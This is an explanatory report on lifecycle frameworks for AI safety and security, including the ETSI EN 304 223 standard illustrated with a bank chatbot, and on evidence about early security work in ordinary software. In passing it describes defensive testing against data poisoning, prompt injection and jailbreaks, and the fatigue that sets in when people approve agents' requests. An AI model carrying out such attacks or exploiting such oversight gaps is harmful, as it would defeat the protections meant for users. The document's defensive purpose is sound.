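# Lifecycle models of AI safety and security: what to do at each phase of development, deployment and operation

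## What is a lifecycle model of AI safety and security?

A lifecycle model of AI safety and security describes the phases that an AI system goes through, from the first plan to everyday use, and the safety and security work due in each. "Model" here means a scheme on paper, not an AI model, which is a computer program that learns from data. Software engineers used such schemes before AI developers did. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) proposed a six-phase version for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The three ideas that run through this version are to deal with problems early, treat release as a decision, and keep monitoring afterwards.

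### How developers make a frontier model

Developers start by gathering text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. They remove duplicates and unwanted content and convert the rest into a form a program can learn from. The AI model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units, and its weights are the numbers that record how strongly those units are connected. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, a text model predicts the next word or piece of a word. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to make a better prediction more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The weights then contain nearly everything the developer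 has paid for, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model and alter it.

Pre-training produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is unrefined. Developers refine it by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, and by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They alternate between these methods and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Then they build the model into a system. For example, ChatGPT is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other software. A system may also include guardrails, which are rules or filters that limit what it accepts or produces.

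Deployment puts the system to use, either inside the company that made it or with outside customers. Some developers keep the weights on their own computers and sell access. Others publish them for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. After deployment, developers collect feedback, repair faults and often fine-tune again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that these stages overlap in practice, and that different organisations may carry out different ones.

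Few developers publish the details, but *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents a family of six language models. The largest has about 375 billion weights. The team pre-trained it on 15.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then on about 1.9 trillion more of carefully selected material. Post-training, the stage of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, took 13.3 days. In that time the team trained five specialist versions of the model, for search, office-type knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions, and merged their weights into a single model in a few minutes. It then tested the merged model, found gaps and addressed them with a last round of fine-tuning. Evaluation ran throughout, but in the team's account the safety check comes after all the training, so a fault that only this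 check can find will not be found until the model is finished.

A commercial example also includes the decision to release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes training on public internet text, public and private datasets, and data generated by other models. The company saved snapshots of the model during training and made a "helpful-only" version, without safeguards, for testing. Outside evaluators examined different versions, and Anthropic considered their findings when deciding whether to launch. It then released the same weights in two forms. Fable 5.1 went on general sale with filters that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted organisations could apply for Mythos 5.1, which has looser filters. The product's safety therefore depended on decisions about access as well as on training.

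### Safety, security, developers and deployers

Safety means preventing an AI system from causing harm, whether through its own behaviour or through misuse. For example, a medical chatbot that gives dangerous advice to an honest patient has a safety problem. Security means protecting the system, its data and its weights against attackers, such as thieves who try to copy the weights.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) instead divides the two by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attacks. The paper gives the example of a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the text, so that the receiver can tell if noise has garbled the message. A checksum doesn't protect against a forger, who can change the text and compute a new one, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret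 key. Under this division, a user who tricks a chatbot into writing malicious code has caused a security failure, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts such misuse under safety. The wider sense of safety is more useful for a lifecycle model, because much of the same testing and filtering helps prevent both accidents and misuse. Safety and security also overlap because, as Lin and colleagues point out, an attacker who takes over a self-driving car can make it crash.

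A developer is an organisation that trains or adapts a model. A deployer uses a model in its own product or operations, as a bank does when it runs a customer-service chatbot on another company's model. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, counts use within an organisation as deployment, so a developer whose staff use its unreleased model is also a deployer. The European Union's AI Act defines the roles a little differently. According to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, a "provider" under the Act develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. A firm that builds a chatbot on someone else's model and sells it under its own brand would be a provider of that chatbot.

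### Why the timing of the work matters

Security logging, an example mentioned by Ee and colleagues, illustrates the reasoning behind a lifecycle model. Suppose a company builds an assistant that reads customers' email and sends replies, and it sends a confidential file to a stranger. The security staff want to know which incoming message caused this. If the engineers decided at the outset to record every message, every action and the link between them, the staff can look it up. If nobody thought about logging until after launch, the assistant may handle messages in a way that leaves no usable trace. The engineers then have to rework finished code, and they still have no record of what already happened.

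Teams use logs only during operation, but they have to design them earlier. A list of safety tasks without dates would not show this dependency. A lifecycle model puts designing the logs in the planning phase and reading them in the operating phase, so each team can see what later teams need from it.

### Three ways of looking at the same risk

Ee and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, began with defence in depth rather than lifecycles. Defence in depth is the principle that safety should not depend on any single safeguard. Their opening example is an American bomber that broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. Three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb failed, and only the fourth, a switch, prevented an explosion.

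It is hard for an AI developer to know which layers it needs and whether they cover enough. Nuclear engineers work with a few well-understood reactor designs and can usually shut the plant down as a fallback. AI systems vary more, change faster and face opponents who search for gaps. AI systems resemble ordinary computer networks in all three respects, so Ee and colleagues turn to cybersecurity. Practitioners in that field never settled on one framework, which Ee and colleagues consider a sensible response to uncertainty. They borrow three approaches, which they call functional, lifecycle and threat-based. Data poisoning, which means planting data in a training set to change how the trained model behaves, illustrates how the three approaches differ.

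A company that takes the functional approach starts from its ongoing duties. The leading example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, which sorts those duties into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The company's managers would ask who is responsible for the risk of poisoned data, whether anyone tracks that risk even while nobody can measure it, and whether several independent safeguards protect against it. These questions stay useful when the technology changes, but they are so general that it can be hard to tell from them what to do first or whether anything is missing.

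Under the lifecycle approach, the managers would ask when poisoned data could get in and what they must do before that point has passed. The natural time to check is during data collection and processing, before the poisoned data can affect the model's weights in training.

The threat-based approach starts with who would want to attack a system and how. To poison a model, an attacker might alter an outside dataset that the developer will later use, tamper with software in the training process, or feed malicious input to a system that keeps learning while people use it. Twitter users did something like the last of these in 2016 to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, which was producing highly offensive messages within 24 hours of its launch. Taking the attacker's view exposes weaknesses in defences that look adequate to the defender. The approach is of little use for harms that involve no attacker,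 such as mass unemployment caused by AI.

Ee and colleagues considered the approaches complementary. They advised developers to begin with the functional one because NIST had already worked it out in the most detail. They thought the lifecycle approach was promising but unfinished.

### The six phases

Their lifecycle closely follows an earlier one from the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, which NIST had also adopted for AI of every kind. They reshaped it around two facts about frontier models. Training is long and expensive, and the finished model has so many possible uses that it needs extensive testing and a gradual release. The phases, with slightly shortened names, are these:

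1. Plan and design. The developer sets down what the model is for and what it is likely to be able to do, chooses its architecture, and estimates whom it may affect. Where possible, it also writes down how the model must behave before later work may go ahead, and has outside experts review its safety plans.
2. Collect and process data. Staff gather, clean and document the data, filter out unsuitable content such as violent material, and check for poisoning.
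3. Train and align. The developer trains the base model on secure computers and restricts access to the weights, to make theft and misuse less likely. It then fine-tunes the model towards the behaviour it wants, using people's judgements of the outputs or feedback from another AI system.
4. Evaluate, iterate and mitigate. Internal and external testers look for dangerous behaviour, partly by red teaming, which means deliberately provoking such behaviour in a safe setting. The developer responds with more fine-tuning or with guardrails. If a serious harm resists both, it warns other organisations and coordinates with them on a delay or on countermeasures.
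5. Staged deployment. Trusted users receive the model first, and wider groups later. Before each significant step the developer assesses the risk again and must be willing not to release. It also decides what to keep secret, including the weights.
6. Operate and monitor. The developer watches for anomalies, misuse and wider effects on society. It limits access if it has to, and goes on fine-tuning in the light of what it observes.

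Ee and colleagues' list covers decisions as well as engineering, because it gives planning and evaluation their own phases. For example, requirements that the developer writes during planning can later be grounds for refusing to proceed at staged deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also counts six stages, but none is for planning or evaluation. It starts with data, separates pre-training from post-training, and mentions tests as part of post-training.

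Although the phases are numbered, the boundaries between them are loose. In the paper, evaluation can overlap with training. OpenAI's 2022 description of its own process treated alignment as a separate stage after initial development, but Ee and colleagues included it in training because alignment methods were still changing.

### What the proposal promises and what it concedes

Ee and colleagues claim several benefits for early safety and security work, four of which they took from NIST's account of secure software development and reworded to cover AI. Early repairs cost less because fewer other parts depend on the faulty one. They compare finding a fault late to discovering that some of the steel in a finished skyscraper's concrete is defective. Early work also addresses risks that arise early, such as data poisoning. It can remove the cause of a recurring fault, such as a testing tool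 that always misses the same class of error. It also reduces friction between those who build a system and those who run and protect it.

"Shift left" means doing safety or security work earlier in the lifecycle, which diagrams draw from left to right. A related aim is security by design, which means building a product so that whole classes of flaw cannot arise or do little damage. Ee and colleagues thought that the 2023 policy debate focused heavily on testing finished models and patching what the tests found, and expected this to become harder as models grew more powerful and complex. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes a similar complaint about safety cases, the structured arguments developers use to try to show that a system is acceptably safe. It objects that many safety cases are arguments that a model does nothing bad once deployed, when they should show that its developers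 made careful decisions throughout.

Separating the phases also draws attention to decisions, above all whether to deploy a model and whether to publish its weights. Treating operation as its own phase makes clear that safety work continues after release, when updates and new uses can cause incidents that earlier testing did not predict. For such cases, the paper recommends deployment corrections, which range from limits on particular users or features to shutting the model down.

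Some work spans multiple phases, such as company governance, openness about what a model can do, and protection against disloyal insiders. A manager who goes through the lifecycle phase by phase may not notice that such work is incomplete, so Ee and colleagues recommend using the functional approach alongside the lifecycle approach.

In 2023 there was also no agreed lifecycle for frontier AI that broke each phase down into specific activities. Without one, a company could not easily tell whether its defences were complete. The paper expressed hope that NIST or the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, would provide one.

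The last limit of lifecycle models is that they are organized around the developer's own activities. Other people also build on an AI model or push it beyond its intended uses. Soon after GPT-4 launched, for example, a large community of programmers began turning it into autonomous agents. Such work isn't among the developer's tasks, so a developer may treat it as someone else's responsibility. Ee and colleagues ask developers to plan explicitly for events outside their immediate control, particularly in the later phases.

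## Which lifecycle frameworks exist for AI, and what do they ask for?

A European standard now provides the kind of detailed lifecycle that Ee and colleagues hoped for, although it covers only security and is meant for AI systems in general, not frontier models. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), contains 72 provisions in five phases. Several older frameworks cover the same ground in less detail, and some cover more than security.

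### The main frameworks

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) adapts the OECD lifecycle that Ee and colleagues started from. Its version has a separate phase for verification and validation, which means checking that the engineers built the system correctly and that it does what its users need. NIST treats safety and security as qualities of a trustworthy system, alongside others such as privacy and fairness. It attaches its recommendations to its four functions rather than to the phases, which mainly show who is involved at each stage.

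*Guidelines for secure AI system development*, published in November 2023 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), divides the lifecycle into four phases and gives advice for each. Twenty-one partner agencies, including ones from Chile, Nigeria and Japan, co-published it, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed. Most items describe an organisation that already follows the advice ("You know where your assets reside"), so it is hard to tell which items matter most.

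Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) describe the AI lifecycle, though risk is not their main subject. ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) defines AI terms and lists eight lifecycle stages, including continuous validation for systems that keep learning. ISO/IEC 5338 (2023) describes processes, which are kinds of work that can recur in several stages.

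The ETSI standard builds on the 2023 guidelines and on the voluntary *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT announced in that document that it would submit the code to ETSI as the basis for a global standard. ETSI published the result as a technical specification in April 2025. It then consulted the national standards bodies of more than 30 European countries, according to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), and adopted the text as a European Standard on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies must therefore publish it as their own standard and withdraw any that conflict with it, but companies have to follow it only if a contract or a regulator requires it.

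| Framework | Phases | Who wrote it | Does it bind anyone? | Safety or security? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD/NIST lifecycle | Plan and design; collect and process data; build and use model; verify and validate; deploy and use; operate and monitor | OECD, adapted by NIST | No | Both, among other aims |
| 2023 agency guidelines | Design; development; deployment; operation and maintenance | NCSC and CISA, with 21 partner agencies | No | Security |
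| ISO/IEC 22989 | Inception; design and development; verification and validation; deployment; operation and monitoring; continuous validation; re-evaluation; retirement | ISO and IEC | No | Neither in particular; it defines terms |
| ISO/IEC 5338 | Processes instead of phases | ISO and IEC | No | Neither in particular; it describes how to organise the work |
| EN 304 223 | Design; development; deployment; maintenance; end of life | ETSI | National standards bodies only | Security |

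The frameworks list similar phases but put testing in different places. The OECD/NIST lifecycle and ISO/IEC 22989 give it its own phase. NCSC and CISA put it in deployment and make a suitable security evaluation a condition of release. The ETSI standard puts it in development, and its deployment phase has only a one-sentence note that pre-deployment testing needs considering too. ISO/IEC 22989 and the ETSI standard also have a phase for retiring a system, whereas NCSC and CISA mention decommissioning only in passing.

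Because these frameworks are restricted to security, they leave out many other risks. NCSC and CISA place safety and fairness tests outside the scope of their guidelines. A hospital could meet every requirement in the ETSI standard with a chatbot that gives dangerous advice to honest patients, because no provision requires its answers to be medically sound. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which explains how to apply the provisions, also excludes misuse from its scope, but notes that measures such as access control, logging and rate limits can make misuse harder.

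### How ETSI distributes its requirements

ETSI groups the 72 provisions under 13 principles, and most of them fall early in the lifecycle.

| Phase | Principles | Provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Four: staff awareness, secure design, threats and risks, human responsibility | 26 |
| Development | Five: assets, infrastructure, supply chain, documentation, testing | 31 |
| Deployment | One: communication with users and others affected | 5 |
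| Maintenance | Two: updates, monitoring | 8 |
| End of life | One: disposal of data and models | 2 |

ETSI places almost four-fifths of its provisions in the phases before deployment. The share of the work done before deployment is smaller, because some of these provisions are continuing duties, such as training staff and maintaining an incident plan.

ETSI's standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The main verb is "shall" in 49 of the provisions and "should" in the other 23. Maintenance is the only phase with more recommendations than requirements, five to three.

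### A bank's assistant: design

Suppose a bank buys access to a language model from an AI company and builds a customer assistant on it. Customers can ask about the bank's products, see their balance and block a lost card. The model runs on the AI company's computers, and the bank's software reaches it through an API, which lets one program use another. ETSI would class the AI company as a developer. It would class the bank as both a developer, because it builds the system around the model, and a system operator, because it runs that system. Whoever controls permissions for the customer data would be a data custodian.

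Before the bank decides to build anything, it has to write down what problem it wants to solve, what security risks AI would bring and how it would reduce them. ETSI's guide, which includes a similar scenario, suggests asking whether the task needs a language model. A more specialised program may produce simple summaries with less risk.

The bank also has to investigate the AI company's security before relying on the company, and should make sure it follows the standard. The guide recommends asking for evidence. To assess the model itself, the bank can consult published documentation and benchmarks or run its own tests.

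The bank must then decide what the assistant may do in its other systems. The standard allows only the permissions the assistant needs for its function, and the bank must assess the risk of each. An assistant that blocks cards needs access to the card system but not permission to make payments. This restriction matters because an attacker may be able to get the model to take unintended actions. The guide recommends listing every connection and permission, then asking a security specialist what harm the assistant could do with them. It also recommends checking what happens if the assistant uses its connections in the wrong order.

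Threat modelling, the systematic search for ways to attack a system, has to cover functions the bank does not use. If the model accepts images but the assistant handles only text, an attacker might still send the model an image, so the bank has to manage that risk, for example by blocking images at the API. If the AI company knows of a threat it cannot remove, it must tell the bank, and the bank must tell its customers.

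The main document from this phase is an audit trail covering models, datasets and prompts. For a chatbot, the guide suggests recording every change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape the model's answers. If the chatbot looks up bank documents before it answers, the bank can also log which ones it retrieved and keep dated copies. An investigator can then work out why a customer received a certain answer, even if the bank has since rewritten the document.

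The provisions on human oversight are weaker. Four of the five are recommendations, including the one on building in the means for people to oversee the system. The fifth is a requirement, but it applies only where the bank counts oversight as a risk control. For example, if the bank relies on an employee to approve each request to unblock a card, it has to build the approval step, verify that it works and maintain it.

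### Development

Much of the development phase concerns the AI company, which has to document where it obtained its public training data. The record should include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. ETSI's reason is that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". The record lets the company check later whether a source reported as poisoned was in its training set, though it doesn't prevent poisoning.

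The AI company must also publish cryptographic hashes for any model components it hands over. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if the file is altered, so an organisation that downloads a model's weights can check that nobody has tampered with them. The hashes don't help the bank, because it uses the model through an API and never receives the file. It has to trust the AI company to run the model that it tested.

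The bank itself must keep an inventory of its models, data, prompts and software, and how they connect. It must build and adjust the assistant in an environment separate from the live service, publish a policy for outsiders who want to report a vulnerability, and write and test plans for incidents and recovery. Its disaster recovery plan must account for attacks on AI in particular, and the bank should be able to restore the system to a known good state.

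If the bank chooses a poorly documented model, perhaps because it is cheaper, it has to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add compensating controls. It must also share the documentation with its customers in an accessible form. Few banks would want to tell customers that they chose a poorly documented model, so this requirement may discourage the choice more than a ban with exceptions would.

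The bank must re-run evaluations on the model it intends to use rather than rely only on the AI company's published results. It must then test the whole assistant before deployment, with the AI company's support, and should bring in independent security testers. The standard does not specify which tests to run or what counts as a pass.

The bank could find more detail in *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, guidance that Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE) based on the ETSI standard in 2026. In one worked example, a government department builds a chatbot for the public. The department checks accuracy with a fixed set of questions and tries jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. It also tries prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read. Testers then try to reach internal documents through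 the chatbot. The bank's testers could try to obtain another customer's balance.

### Deployment

All five deployment provisions are about informing and supporting users. The bank has to tell customers how it will use and store their data, including whether anyone reads their conversations or trains a model on them. If the AI company has this information, it must provide it. The bank must also explain the assistant's limits and likely failures, and tell customers about updates that affect security. It should help them during and after a security incident, following a procedure set out in their contract.

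No provision in this phase covers the decision to release the system. Suppose the testers find that one attack in 500 reveals another customer's balance. Earlier provisions require the bank to design the assistant to withstand attacks and to manage the risks it finds. But they let an operator weigh the cost of each control against its own tolerance for risk, and they don't specify who decides whether the assistant is ready or what evidence would justify a delay. The bank could complete every test required by the standard and launch the assistant without anyone having decided whether it was ready.

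The Irish guidance fills much of this gap. NCSC-IE moves testing into the deployment phase and asks whether the organisation set its readiness criteria before the tests began, so that it cannot lower them to suit the results. It also asks whether someone formally signed off the system against those criteria, and whether the organisation has tested a way to switch the system off or return to an earlier version. In the chatbot example, the department first releases an internal version to a small group of caseworkers and later releases a public version. A steering group approves each step.

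### Maintenance and end of life

Once the assistant is in use, the AI company has to provide security updates where possible and have a plan for cases where it cannot. It should test a major update as thoroughly as a new model. It should also help the bank prepare for changes, for example by offering early access to the new version or a versioned API, which lets a customer keep using the old model for a time. These are only recommendations, so a bank that wants to avoid an overnight change in its assistant's behaviour should write them into its contract.

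The standard requires the bank to log what the system and its users do. It recommends, but does not require, analysing those logs for anomalies, intrusions and gradual changes in behaviour. A bank could therefore conform without reading its logs until something goes wrong. NCSC-IE gives a more concrete example, an office assistant bought from a supplier. The security team reviews the log every month. It also checks that no update has reset the option that keeps the department's material out of the supplier's training data.

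When the bank retires the assistant, it must involve the data custodians and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. The bank never held the model's weights, so it has to delete things like conversation logs, prompts and copies of documents. The standard's two end-of-life provisions don't mention copies of the conversations that the AI company may hold. In the Irish examples, the supplier has to confirm that it has deleted stored prompts and outputs, and the department revokes the system's credentials and records what it deleted, when, and who did it.

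### Systems with several agents

The bank might later divide the work among several AI agents, which are programs that plan and act with little supervision. One could read the customer's message, another could look up the account and a third could block the card. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, March 2026) examines how well existing frameworks cover the risks of such multi-agent systems. The study responds to a NIST request for information.

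The team compiled a technical description of multi-agent systems in 86 chapters. It then had a generative AI model search the description for threats and explain how each one differed from the known risks of a single AI model. This produced about 1,700 candidates, which a certified specialist in AI agents reviewed. The final list has 193 items in nine categories. The team scored 16 security and governance frameworks against every item on a three-point scale, and treated an average of 2 as the minimum acceptable score.

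Coverage was poor. Non-determinism, meaning that the same agents may act differently on the same input, was the weakest category, with an average of 1.231 across all the frameworks. Data leakage was next at 1.340, and five threats had no coverage in any framework. The Agentic Security Initiative of OWASP, a software security non-profit, had the best overall coverage, at 65.3%, and also ranked first for the design phase. A generative AI toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office ranked first for development and operation, so a team that picked the best framework for design would need another one later in the lifecycle.

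The 65.3% figure is consistent with Nguyen and colleagues' statement that no framework covers a majority of any category if it is a share of the maximum score. On a scale from one to three, it would then equal an average of 1.96, slightly below the team's minimum, and a framework that ignored every threat would still get 33%. The team also deliberately made the test hard by leaving out threats that earlier guidance already covered for single models. The low scores therefore show that the frameworks lag behind multi-agent systems, but reveal little about how useful they are for a simpler assistant.

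One of the listed threats applies to the bank, where an employee may approve a request to "update customer record" without knowing that the agents will change the live database directly. If five agents each ask for approval, the employee may soon start approving requests without reading them. The bank would have the human oversight that ETSI recommends, but that oversight would provide little protection.

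### Adoption and conformity assessment in 2026

National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the ETSI standard. Slovenia's edition of ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026) appeared on 6 January. In the UK, DSIT had promised to align its code with the standard. Early in the year, *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, from the technology trade association techUK, reported that this would happen soon.

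Ireland's NCSC-IE went further and adapted the standard. It condensed the 13 principles into seven, turned the provisions into questions for managers and linked them to CyFun, the general cybersecurity framework it recommends to public bodies. The guidance is advisory, and NCSC-IE refers organisations that want formal conformity to the ETSI documents.

These publications show that governments and standards bodies have taken up the standard, but not how many companies follow it or whether those companies suffer fewer successful attacks.

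The standard refers to a separate specification, TS 104 216, for how to assess a system against its provisions, but techUK described that specification as still in development when the standard came out. Early adopters could therefore claim to follow the standard before ETSI had finished its method for checking the claim. Training was available sooner through AIQI Consortium's *ETSI EN 104 223 Course*, which teaches the 13 principles and 72 provisions. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, hosts the course.

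In January, ETSI (2026) announced another specification, TS 104 008, as a method for assessing AI systems automatically and continuously. ETSI argues that a single audit is not enough for systems that developers keep retraining and updating. The specification covers safety, quality and transparency as well as security, and supports the monitoring that the EU's AI Act requires after a product goes on the market.

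The ETSI standard is less closely tied to the Act. ETSI has mapped the standard's provisions to the Act and says the standard can help organisations meet the Act's cybersecurity rules, particularly for high-risk systems. But according to NCSC-IE, two other European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are preparing the specification designed for compliance with those rules. A bank that follows the ETSI standard will have done much of the relevant security work but may still not comply with the Act.

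## Does dealing with security early pay off in ordinary software?

The ETSI standard's emphasis on early work comes from ordinary software, where engineers have argued for it since at least the 1970s and have sometimes measured the results. Their measurements show that choosing tools that rule out a whole kind of flaw works well, but there is little evidence for the popular claim that a late repair costs a hundred times as much as an early one.

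### Where "shift left" comes from

*Shift-Left Testing* (Smith, 2001) gave the idea its name. Larry Smith tested a version of the Unix operating system at the computer maker Digital/Compaq. Programmers there worked for a while before assembling a complete version of the product and handing it to a separate testing department. If the version failed to build, the testers had nothing to do. When they did find a bug, they usually reported it to a manager rather than to the programmer who could fix it.

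The security team then decided to replace the login system, and Smith joined them on the first day. Smith wrote the test specification while the programmers were still writing the functional specification. It required the new code to write certain messages to a system log, because a successful login did not prove that the code was working properly. This requirement was "essentially free" because the programmers had not started coding, and Smith thought it would probably have been impractical later.

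Smith says that most versions then needed at least 75 percent less test hardware, and that bugs that used to take days to fix took minutes. This is one engineer's account of one project, and part of the gain came from walking over to a programmer's desk instead of filing a report. The article also says that bugs are cheaper to fix when found early, but supports this only by calling it "well known".

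Smith thought programmers were bad at finding bugs and wanted specialist testers to join them sooner. A reader disagreed in *Letters* (Dr. Dobb's, 2001), arguing that devising good tests takes some of the same skills as writing good programs. Later practice has mostly followed the reader's view. Ee and colleagues, for example, expect security experts will usually find it easier to teach programmers good habits than to do the work for them.

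### Microsoft's lifecycle and the move to a loop

Microsoft applied the same thinking to security. In the early 2000s it made a set of practices mandatory for its own programmers, and other companies later adopted this Security Development Lifecycle. It has five core phases, with training before them and incident response after them. The 2010 version lists 16 practices, including these:

- Requirements: the team sets security requirements and decides how serious a bug must be to block release.
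- Design: it carries out threat modelling and reduces the number of places an attacker can reach.
- Implementation: programmers avoid functions with a bad security record and run static analysis, in which a tool searches the code for faults without running it.
- Verification: testers run the program and try fuzzing, which means feeding it large amounts of random or malformed input to see what breaks.
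- Release: the team prepares an incident response plan and holds a final security review.

A company that introduces all these practices together cannot easily tell which of them reduced its flaws, or whether their timing mattered.

The scheme assumes the waterfall model, in which a team finishes one phase before starting the next. That model still suits aircraft software, where safety requires a rigid process, but it works much less well for a company that releases new features every week. Microsoft has since cut the list to 12 practices and, as Ee and colleagues noted in 2023, no longer assigns them to phases.

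DevSecOps, short for development, security and operations, became popular in the early 2010s. It builds on DevOps, which brought programmers together with the people who run the finished software to release changes faster. Suppose an online shop changes its payment page. Automated tools scan the new code for known faults, build the page, test it and release it the same afternoon. The next day, the team sees from its monitoring that someone is trying thousands of stolen passwords, and plans to limit login attempts in the next release. The US Defense Department draws this process as an infinity loop, with security in every part.

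When development is a loop, the project has no single beginning, so "left" can only mean the start of the next change. The attack on the shop, for example, came late for one release and early for the next. NIST still recommends shifting left whatever lifecycle a team uses. But in 2023 there was no agreed list of the practices that make up DevSecOps, so two companies could claim to follow it while doing quite different things. This makes its overall effect hard to measure.

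### Finding a flaw early and ruling it out

Shift left is about when people do security work, while security by design is about what can go wrong in the product at all and who has to deal with it. The two often go together.

Suppose a photo app sets aside 1,000 bytes of memory for an image, and a malicious file delivers 1,200. If the app is written in C or C++ and doesn't check the length, it may write the extra 200 bytes over whatever comes next in memory. An attacker who chooses those bytes carefully can take control of the app. This is called a buffer overflow. It is one of several kinds of memory-safety flaw, which are flaws that let a program read or write memory it shouldn't.

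A team that shifts left might fuzz the image code during development, see it crash and add the missing check, so the flaw never reaches users. But the language still allows the same mistake in the next function, and testing may miss it.

A team that practises security by design might write the app in a memory-safe language such as Rust. Ordinary Rust code checks that each write fits in the space set aside for it and stops the program if it does not. The malicious photo could still crash the app but could not take it over, even if the programmer never thought about oversized files.

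Developers usually choose a language early, but they can change it later. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) describes how Google's security team replaced old C code with Rust in giflib, an image-processing library that was already in use. AI did much of the translation, under human oversight. Differential fuzzing, which gives two programs the same generated inputs and compares what they do, can reveal where a translation behaves differently from the original. Although the work came very late in the library's life, it removed the source of a whole class of flaws.

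Dealing with security early also shifts the burden from users to manufacturers. If a router ships with a standard password, every owner has to know about the danger and change it. The manufacturer can solve the problem once for everybody by making the router unusable until its owner chooses a password. The title of CISA's white paper on security by design, *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, refers to this shift.

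### Do late repairs cost a hundred times more?

The usual economic argument for early work goes back to the American software engineer Barry Boehm, who reported in 1976 that faults cost more to fix the longer they remain. His 1981 textbook, *Software Engineering Economics*, made the pattern famous. The reasoning is the same as in Ee and colleagues' skyscraper comparison, because changing one sentence in a list of requirements may mean changing hundreds of lines of code.

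*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the evidence. One of Boehm's charts shows the cost of fixing a requirements fault rising about 40-fold by acceptance testing, when users try the product. Another shows a 100-fold rise before delivery for large projects and a much flatter curve for small ones. The data came from large systems of the 1970s at IBM, the telephone companies GTE and Bell Labs, and the defence contractor TRW. The individual data points were never public, and some sources measured "cost" in calendar time while others measured it in effort or price.

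Many later writers repeated the curve without adding data. Menzies and colleagues examined a table of nine sources for the rising cost of errors, from a 2004 report on NASA projects. Only Boehm's book used real data from multiple projects. Several entries were made-up teaching examples, and one series that rose from 1 to 10, 100 and 1,000 had no stated source.

People often quote another hundredfold figure, credited to the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute", alongside Boehm's. It has no traceable data and is separate from the IBM data that Boehm used. At a workshop, IBM participants reported that faults in large projects cost 117 times as much to fix after delivery as early on, but they did not supply the data.

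Some of the better-documented cases show much smaller increases. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain non-critical faults took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late. But a 1995 report from the telecoms company Nortel found that patching software in customers' hands cost far more than fixing it during system testing.

Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in 171 projects that ran between 2006 and 2014, including banking systems, web portals and medical devices. All the teams used the Team Software Process, a method in which programmers time their own work and record where each fault arose and where they removed it. The researchers divided the time a team spent on a review or test by the number of faults dealt with there. The results below are medians, in minutes per fault.

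| Where the fault arose | First review | Unit test | Integration test | System test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Coding | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

Unit tests check one piece of a program, integration tests check the pieces together, and system tests check the whole. Most of the differences in fix time between stages were too small or too uncertain to be statistically significant. The one exception was faults from project planning, which took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 minutes in unit testing.

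The way repair time was counted makes this result more convincing. Dividing total testing time by the number of faults tends to exaggerate how long late repairs take, because large test suites take a long time to run even when they find few faults. A 40-fold rise should still have been easy to see, but a two- or threefold rise might have been missed because repair times varied so much. For requirements faults that reached system testing, the middle half of repair times spanned 108 minutes.

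The study has other limits. Typical teams had six or seven people and worked for about two months, so the results may not apply to a project as large as an operating system. The researchers did not separate serious faults from trivial ones. Two of the four worked for the institute that developed and promoted the Team Software Process, which they disclosed. Most importantly, the data stop before delivery, so they omit the costs of emergency patches, stolen records and customers who never install the update. These may be the largest costs of a security flaw.

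Early work may still have helped in these projects. The teams removed 44% of their faults before they began coding, and this discipline may be one reason the remaining faults were easy to fix, along with modern programming tools. Menzies and colleagues conclude only that managers can't assume a steep rise in every project. Many in the field had assumed one. When the researchers asked a small group of professional programmers about 11 supposed laws of software engineering, the most widely accepted was that requirements errors are most expensive to fix in production.

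### Fewer memory-safety flaws in Android

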